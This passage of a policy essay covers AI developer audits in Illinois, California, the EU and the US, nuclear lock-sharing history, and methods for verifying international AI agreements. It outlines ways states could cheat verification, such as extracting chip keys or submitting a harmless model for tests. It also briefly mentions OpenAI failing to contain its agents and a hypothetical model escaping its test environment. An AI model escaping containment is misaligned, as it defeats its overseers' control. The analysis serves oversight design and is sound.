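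Factors other than the forum probably explain part of this difference. The forum's members include the richest developers, which face the most public scrutiny, and companies that care about safety policies are more likely to join a group that discusses them. Two of the six joined only in May 2024, seven months before the scoring period ended. Studies of workplace safety advice have the same problem.

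A shared standard is a more convincing example of help. Many companies that label AI-generated images and audio use a common technical system, so none of them has to invent its own. The eight companies that made image or audio models scored an average of 84 percent for labelling. Several of them helped design the system, which suggests that they were willing from the start, but companies can act on that willingness more easily when the tool already exists.

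Small developers receive less help than one might expect. California's CalCompute initiative is meant to widen access to computing power, but a start-up with weak security needs engineers more than it needs computing power. In the European Union, the AI Act requires member states to offer regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's guidance. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is also protected from administrative fines, which makes it safer to admit a problem. But the sandboxes are mainly for developers of particular applications, such as medical tools, and not for a young company trying to protect its model weights from foreign intelligence services.

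### Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which may differ in detail from the signed law, applies the requirement to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year to check that it has published a safety framework, followed it and met the law's other transparency requirements.

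The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of influence, but an auditor who reports too many problems can still lose next year's contract, as in Gujarat.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, along with other material it reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and take no copies. The audit report must describe any serious departure from the rules and recommend improvements, so the auditor gives some advice as well as a verdict. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the attorney general also receives only a redacted version.

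The audit could be the state's main source of information about weak security. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. An auditor can check the safeguards before a theft happens, because the framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights.

### California

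California has begun by regulating the auditors, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The text of the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how it will designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending an auditor over false statements, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. The second, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state AI law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and those who break the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general.

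Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. In a press release, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes the framework in SB 813, which he wrote, as voluntary. A developer that wants an audit may pay the auditor at market rates and negotiate what the auditor can see. One practical reason to get an audit may be that, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

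California may soon require audits of AI companies. A panel of four experts proposed this in recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors, consider assigning them to companies, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

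Assigning auditors would remove part of that pressure, though the Gujarat experiment also paid them centrally and made surprise rechecks of their work. The California panel proposes a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to CalCompute instead of paying for rechecks. Starting 7 December, legislators can introduce bills based on the panel's recommendations.

### The European Union

The European Commission has had the strongest powers since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these aren't enough or it suspects a serious risk, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access to the model and its source code. The developer doesn't choose these experts, so they don't risk losing a contract with it.

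The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies are still largely responsible for their own routine checks. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can decide who does the work, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Internal auditors are company employees or contractors who report to the board. They can see more than most outsiders and can work continuously, but the board that receives their findings also wants the company to succeed.

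### Voluntary audits in the United States

At the end of September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, and work with an external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and should ensure that the company fixes any problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method.

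Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model while the company is still training it, when a problem may be easier to correct. But the pledges are voluntary, so each company can decide whom to admit and how to respond to their findings. An evaluator who shares an office with the developers may also come to see them as colleagues.

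Congress could turn these promises into legal requirements. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would embed outside evaluators in leading AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. As of late November 2026, no federal proposal of this kind had become law, according to Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

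| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Unredacted documents, under the developer's security rules | Published summary; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | By agreement | No automatic penalty; possible evidence in a lawsuit |
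| EU AI Act | Commission | Commission | Documents, model and source code | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | By agreement | Board committee oversees repairs |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Depends on the agreement | Inside the company, on agreed terms | Developer decides |

### When a fine is cheaper than a delay

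The Illinois law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company covered. If delaying a model for a month would cost that company a tenth of its sales in that month, it would lose about $4.2 million, more than the maximum fine for a repeat violation. A company that cared only about money would then release the model and pay the fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

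Each violation can bring a separate fine, and a bad audit could also put off customers or help someone who sues the company. These penalties may well be enough for testing, reporting and basic security, where a company gains little from a breach. But the Illinois law is much weaker at enforcing a promise to hold back a valuable model. The EU's maximum fine is far larger, at $300 million for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, and the Commission can also take the model off the market.

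Another weakness of the Illinois audit is that it mostly compares a company with its own framework, which the company can rewrite as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If audits become stricter, companies may respond by making weaker commitments. The California panel proposes that the state set baseline standards that every company must meet, which would also reduce the advantage each company gives up by complying.

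### Should audits be mandatory?

A voluntary audit appeals most to a company that expects to pass. Outsiders learn little from a refusal, because the company may have something to hide or may only want to protect trade secrets. A mandatory audit covers companies that would refuse for either reason. It also gives audit firms steady demand, so they have more reason to hire and train specialists.

The approach behind California's existing AI safety law offers a further argument. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026) notes that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so it makes sense to let them design their own safeguards and have governments check their claims. Officials can then avoid setting technical rules that may soon be out of date. But this trust depends on good checks, and the report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating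 models.

Supporters also compare AI audits with financial ones. In Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Bruce Barcott notes that accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example supports the idea that auditors have something to lose, but it also shows that this risk does not always stop them from approving false accounts.

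Some people worry that there aren't enough qualified auditors. Experts' moves between institutions suggest that the field is small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one co-author has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the paper's advisers has gone to OpenAI. If the same few people write the rules, run the companies' policy teams and carry out the audits, it will be hard to expand audits quickly or to keep auditors independent.

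But the shortage is more severe for some kinds of audit than for others. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes scarce AI safety specialists. Checking access controls, logs and the protection of weights mostly takes ordinary security and IT skills, which many audit firms already have. So the shortage is a weaker objection to audits of weight security than to audits of models. Weight security is also the area with the least public evidence of compliance on the score card. If audit firms inspected basic security controls, more of the specialists would be free to test models or help developers.

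Critics also argue that the standards aren't ready. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. This is a serious problem for the Illinois law, which requires audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. Its first audits are due from 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for finishing its rules for designating auditors. But people rarely develop good audit standards without doing audits. The first Illinois audits could concentrate on easily checked facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, and leave harder judgements until methods improve.

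Even a good standard can go out of date. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, while findings about access rules or the board's role stay useful for longer. A yearly audit is therefore reasonable for a company's procedures but a poor way to decide whether its newest model is safe. Embedded evaluators could keep up with releases if they had enough access and could report to someone other than the developer.

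An auditor with enough access to judge a company's security could also leak its secrets. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk, such as giving auditors more sensitive information only when they need it, making them work in a secure room, and ending their access at a set time. The Illinois law allows similar restrictions. Some of these measures also make auditing harder, because an auditor who can't copy a log or take notes has trouble proving later what the log contained.

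Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast. She also co-wrote a paper warning that companies could capture the auditors or use audit requirements to keep smaller competitors out. Exempting small developers, as Illinois does, reduces the second risk, but a small company can still have a dangerous model and weak security. Helping such a company would make more sense than requiring an audit it can't afford.

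Large AI companies may support audits because they want a fair rule that binds their competitors, or because they prefer a mild federal law to stricter state ones. Anthropic's draft bill has features that fit both explanations. It would impose a real duty on outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce, who would have to report any imminent serious risk within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But it would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, and the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of enormous harm. Officials could therefore learn of a danger through strong audits and still not be allowed to stop it.

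### Comparing help and audits

The score card doesn't show whether AI companies respond better to help or to audits, because it doesn't record how much of either a company received. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of voluntary and mandatory AI policies, but that is a separate question, since a government can offer help under either kind of policy and a company can volunteer for an audit. The Illinois audits might provide some evidence, but they don't begin until 2028.

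There are too few leading AI developers for a study like the one in Gujarat, but researchers could compare sites or teams within a company. Suppose a developer has 20 groups with access to sensitive models. It could choose ten at random to receive a security engineer for a month, and give the other ten an unannounced inspection. Six months later, an independent team could count the people on each group's access list who don't need access, and try to steal a harmless test file from each group.

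Engineers in such a trial would talk to each other, so inspecting one group might make the others more careful. A company that agreed to take part would also be more likely to be willing to comply. The results would give some evidence about access controls, where the main obstacles are effort and attention, but not about whether the company would give up a profitable launch.

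## Assistance and verification between rival states on AI

Nobody can make the United States or China admit inspectors from the other, the way Illinois can make an AI developer hire an auditor. A government therefore needs a rival state's consent both to help that state keep an AI safety commitment and to check that it does. The government may also hesitate to help, because methods that make a rival's AI safer can make it more powerful. The United States faced a similar problem when it was deciding which rivals to help with nuclear weapons safety.

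### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone without its code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States introduced PALs in the early 1960s, partly because it kept bombs at allied bases in Europe with only a few American guards. The first PALs were little more than combination locks. Later ones were electronic devices inside the warhead, and some disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

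A permissive action link (PAL) can stop a thief or a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon, but not a government that decides to use its own. A state that helps a rival install PALs therefore makes an unauthorised attack on itself less likely without weakening the rival's deterrent. Although such assistance seems to benefit both sides, the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some rivals and withheld it from others. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) to explain why.

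The Soviet Union learned about PALs between 1961 and 1963, a period that included the Cuban missile crisis. American officials wanted Moscow to adopt the locks, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech. The basic idea was most of the help Soviet engineers needed, and they could work out the rest themselves. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that early PALs were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about weapons.

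By the 1990s the technology was much harder to share. A modern PAL has to fit the warhead's electronics, so explaining it in detail may reveal how the warhead works. The recipient also needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. Engineers from the two countries have to work side by side to pass it on, which Ding argues requires trust between them.

American and Russian engineers had some of that trust. Their weapons laboratories began exchanging visits in 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. This cooperation, which Ding traces up to 2007, ran alongside the much larger Cooperative Threat Reduction programme.

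US contacts with China, which Ding studies from 1990 to 1999, began later. The two countries' weapons laboratories started technical exchanges in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 they demonstrated in Beijing a system for protecting nuclear material. The exchanges ended in 1999, after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The United States never shared PALs with China.

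Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might seize one. The United States provided training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites, but not permissive action links (PALs). The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the help the United States can give a country in Pakistan's position. Pakistan was also wary, because it suspected that an American device inside its warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch". Ding's study of this case ends in 2003.

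Four cases can't settle the question. Relations between governments explain part of the pattern, since Washington shared complex technology with Moscow when the two were on fairly good terms but didn't share it with Beijing when it suspected Beijing of espionage. But American officials told the Soviet Union about PALs despite the worst crisis of the Cold War, which supports Ding's view that the technology itself matters. Trust between engineers also depends partly on politics, because weapons scientists can't visit a rival's laboratory unless both governments let them.

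Such contacts are easy to lose. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. By 2026, strategic competition had derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. NTI and two Chinese organisations still brought experts from both countries to the centre for talks in July 2026. Because of these talks, some of the relevant experts will know each other if the governments want an agreement, though the talks can't replace one.

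### Safer technology, riskier use

American officials had another reason to withhold PALs from Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), they feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to readiness. If a lock halved the chance that someone would misuse each weapon on alert, but made the government comfortable enough to put four times as many on alert, the total risk would double.

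RAND sees the same danger in AI. A government that can control its AI systems better is more likely to use them in its armed forces, where a marginally safer system might still fail and start a crisis. This matters less if the government intends to deploy the system anyway, because making the system more reliable then reduces the risk.

For some AI safety measures, as for the early PALs, a recipient needs little more than the idea. Any competent engineer can understand the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data by reading the published document. Other measures depend on experience. A team that has tested dozens of models knows which tools and instructions bring out abilities that standard tests miss, and a rival would learn much more from working with that team than from reading its published results.

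China already suspects hidden access in American AI hardware, much as Pakistan did with PALs. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chips the company sold in China. American legislators had recently proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but outsiders can't easily verify that, and any American safety device for Chinese data centres would raise the same suspicion.

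### What to share

Before sharing a safety method, a government needs to know what the method could add to a rival's systems and what the exchange could reveal about its own. Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of technical work, considering whether cooperation would advance AI generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

| Area | What a rival's systems could gain | What cooperation could expose | Less risky work |
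|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Usually little, though some methods could uncover unknown properties of a model | Chip designs and data-centre security | Confirming how much computing a training run used |
| Protocols and best practices | Little, because they mostly record shared knowledge | Little, unless they cover national security in detail | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident |
| Shared infrastructure | Computing power and general software, which also serve ordinary AI research | National infrastructure; shared systems that a partner could tamper with | Software for running tests |
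| Evaluation methods | Techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and a score to aim for | Knowledge of cyberattacks and access to the models under test | Testing for false or biased output |

Methods for testing a model can also improve its performance, which helps explain the row on evaluation methods. A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could become has to get the best performance out of it. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their systems. Similarly, a technique that draws out a model's hacking ability in a test could also be used to hack more effectively.

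Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification tools and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. They base this on reasoning about the technology, not on a study of past exchanges. They also don't assess how much cooperation in each area would help, so an area might be safe to share partly because it matters little. A shared definition of an AI incident, for example, reveals almost nothing, but it won't prevent incidents unless someone acts on reports that use it.

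RAND is more cautious about technical work in general. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that rate highly. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow Communist Party ideology. RAND also notes that interpretability research, which examines how models work internally, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency especially helps Chinese developers because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

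China's researchers would probably discover many of the same methods on their own. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if progress accelerates. This argument is strongest for methods a company has kept secret, since withholding a published method gains nothing. The United States would also have to weigh any advantage it kept against the risk that a poorly controlled Chinese model would cause harm abroad during those months.

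RAND therefore recommends starting with less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks, where to set danger thresholds and how to run a safety institute. It notes that all three Chinese regulations on AI systems in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from China about this. RAND and Bucknall and colleagues both favour cooperation on such procedures, and differ mainly over whether rivals should develop verification technology together.

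Protecting model weights is a harder case. If China helped an American company protect its weights from criminals, or the United States helped a Chinese one, both countries would be safer from anyone who wanted to misuse the model. But the same protection would keep out the helper's own spies, so a government that relies on espionage to follow a rival's progress would be helping to cut off its best source. Bucknall and colleagues suggest working together on common standards for securing weights while each side keeps its actual defences confidential. This limits what the helper learns about the rival's weaknesses, but it doesn't remove the conflict with espionage.

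### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verification begin with the chips that train and run the most capable models, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, while model weights are easy to copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one state could locate another's AI chips, check that data centres aren't running prohibited training runs, and confirm that a safety test is genuine.

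Inspectors could begin locating chips with existing technology by visiting the data centres that a state declares, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. But nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that they can conclude little from declared sites alone. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, which may be well hidden. Chips are easier to track than such buildings are to find, but if anyone smuggled chips out before the first count, later counts wouldn't reveal them.

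A chip could also report its own location. It would exchange signals with servers around the world, which would measure how long it took to reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip would use to prove its identity. A state that extracted the key could put it in another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere it wasn't.

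Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Under a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre records every job its chips run, and inspectors confirm enough of these jobs to show that the remaining chip time is too short for a prohibited one. Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92 percent of them to rule out a violation. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with half as many calculations, inspectors would have to account for 96 percent.

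Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Ten smaller data centres could each have too little unexplained time to look suspicious but together have enough for the run. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because a state that breaks an agreement will probably do it secretly.

An inspector could confirm a job by rerunning part of it on other machines and comparing the results. Those machines would have to be at a site that both states trusted not to leak the code or data, and no such site exists. Measuring power use would reveal less of the code and data, but a state could try to disguise one kind of work as another.

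Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions need to send out only text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only very slow connections outside it. The group could still serve users but would be nearly useless for a large training run spread over many groups. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

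A state could cheat on a safety test by submitting a harmless model and deploying a different one. Some chips have a secure area that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. A tester could use it to confirm that the tested model is the one deployed. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state. Even a secure test would be of limited use, because evaluations cannot yet establish many of the properties that governments care about.

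When Scher and Thiergart wrote, most of these methods still needed years of research. But they thought engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, in under two years and then add it to existing chips. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the job the chip's owner declared. Some versions could also control the chip's connections to other chips. This would make them powerful tools for inspectors, but also very similar to the kill switch Pakistan feared.

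In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues combine six largely independent methods to make up for the weakness of each. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If six fully independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of revealing a given violation, at least one would reveal it about 88 percent of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a state that planned a violation carefully would try to defeat several methods at once. Baker and colleagues also stress that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to break it.

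Both reports depend heavily on access. Scher and Thiergart observe that inspectors who enter a data centre can often make up for missing technology, but they assume that governments have enough political will to let them in, which is a large assumption for the United States and China. Interviewing employees also works less well where they fear prison for speaking to a foreign inspector.

Export controls on chips can make verification easier or harder. They can keep most AI computing in a few countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part. But they give China a reason to build its own chips, and inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories as well. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).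 A system that tracks only American-designed chips would cover less the longer China has to develop its own supply.

### Building verification tools together

Rivals are more likely to accept a verification device if they have both helped design it. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar for nuclear tests. Their 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the yields. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured one of the other's tests. The experiment helped the two governments agree on methods, and the treaty entered into force in 1990, though improved political relations also contributed.

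Joint work of this kind is also assistance, because it gives each side equipment and knowledge it needs to prove its own compliance. It lowers the implementation cost, k, and, if the tools work, raises the detection probability, p. It also avoids much of the usual competition for experts between assistance and verification, because an engineer who helps design a good chip monitor contributes to both.

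A partner could hide a flaw in the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying large rewards to anyone who finds such a flaw. Openness would help with the fear of hidden access too, since each state could examine the design. For hardware, a state would also want to check that the devices in its data centre match the design, perhaps by taking apart a few chosen at random.

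The tools should also show inspectors no more than they need. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, limited the sensors to an agreed resolution. The host could inspect the aircraft before the flight or provide its own aircraft instead. An AI monitor could similarly report whether a training run exceeded a threshold without showing what the model was for. It may be harder to limit what people see when they inspect a data centre, because an expert counting chips will also notice how the owner protects them.

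Helping a state secure a model's weights can also make it easier to verify an agreement on how that state uses the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely, because inspectors can't monitor copies they don't know about. This works only if the developer hasn't released the weights, and several leading Chinese developers publish theirs.

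### Capable rivals and states without regulators

A capable rival rarely needs general help with AI safety. China has skilled researchers and large companies. Its main reason to break a demanding agreement would be fear of falling behind or hope of getting ahead. Assistance can't remove either, but verification can reduce the fear.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this works in the compliance model. Suppose a state's implementation cost is 2, complying brings it a benefit of 4, and it would lose 20 if others caught it cheating. By complying, it also gives up a lead worth 10 if its rival complies, or falls behind and loses 30 if its rival cheats. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to do either, its expected forgone advantage, g, is 20. Its net cost of complying is then 18, so it will comply only if its chance of being caught cheating is at least 90 percent. If inspections convince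 it that its rival is complying, g falls to 10 and its net cost to 8, so a 40 percent chance of being caught is enough.

Good inspections therefore give a state two reasons to comply, because they make its own cheating riskier and its rival's cheating less likely. But the state could still gain a lead by breaking an agreement that its rival was keeping. Deterring that requires a penalty, and between rivals the most likely penalty is that the other side stops complying too. This penalty is a weak deterrent if a few months of cheating can win a lead that the other side can't recover from.

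Many other states have no AI developers that could threaten anyone's lead, so they give up little by accepting safety rules. But they may have no officials who can evaluate a model or inspect a data centre. Suppose such a state promises to track the AI chips on its territory, and a foreign company rents a building there to house 5,000 of them. The state needs an inventory, inspectors who know what to look for, and a law that lets them in. Assistance can supply most of this, as the IAEA's COMPASS programme does when it helps governments account for nuclear material.

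Some of the tools already exist. Britain's Inspect software for testing AI models is free, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation developed a similar platform called Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which includes Kenya as well as several rich countries, has used both in a joint testing exercise. Bucknall and colleagues consider testing software fairly safe to share, and a regulator with few staff can learn a lot by joining someone else's test. But such a regulator also needs computers to run the software and staff who will stay once companies can offer them more money.

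"Capacity-building" in AI often has little to do with safety commitments. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, that called for helping developing countries with AI. Much of it concerns access to the technology and its benefits. A country may reasonably prefer this to inspectors, but a donor shouldn't count a new computing centre as progress towards safety. An unsupervised centre could even make a commitment on AI chips harder to keep.

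The distinction between these two kinds of state isn't absolute. A powerful country can lack a particular ability, just as OpenAI, a rich company, has failed at times to contain its agents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that before the United States and China could reliably alert each other, both would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Assistance with such a system could help even a government that has the world's best engineers.

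### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, China and the United States announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical and don't mention inspections. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

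US and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new dialogue might involve more assistance. On 10 November 2026 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The risk would depend on which practices they share. Demonstrating how to bring out a model's hacking ability could reveal far more than explaining who has to approve a release.

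Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff reported a broader account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but an auditor would need to know which systems and decisions the promise covers. Even then, compliance would be hard to check, since a small software change might let a weapon act without human approval.

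Xi called for closer coordination in Shenzhen, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

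Experts disagree about how much the talks should attempt. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the modest results in September might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argued that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought the talks could help each side understand the risks. RAND is more ambitious and argues that experts should build relationships now, even without a specific project, because governments may need those relationships quickly later. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, since regular meetings of engineers cost little and don't require a treaty.

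The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement. VOA reported that Triolo expects either government might use it if an autonomous agent broke into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

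Each government would weigh a call against staying silent, much as a party does when deciding whether to report its own breach. If an American company's agents shut down a Chinese hospital, Washington would have a strong reason to call, because Beijing would soon notice the damage and might take it for an attack. If a model instead escaped its test environment in California and did no visible harm in China, reporting it would reveal a weakness and perhaps a secret capability, and China might never find out otherwise. The channel is therefore likely to work best for accidents that the other side would discover anyway, where an early call could still prevent retaliation. A government would need some reason to admit an accident that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a promise that the other side would respond with technical help rather than new sanctions.
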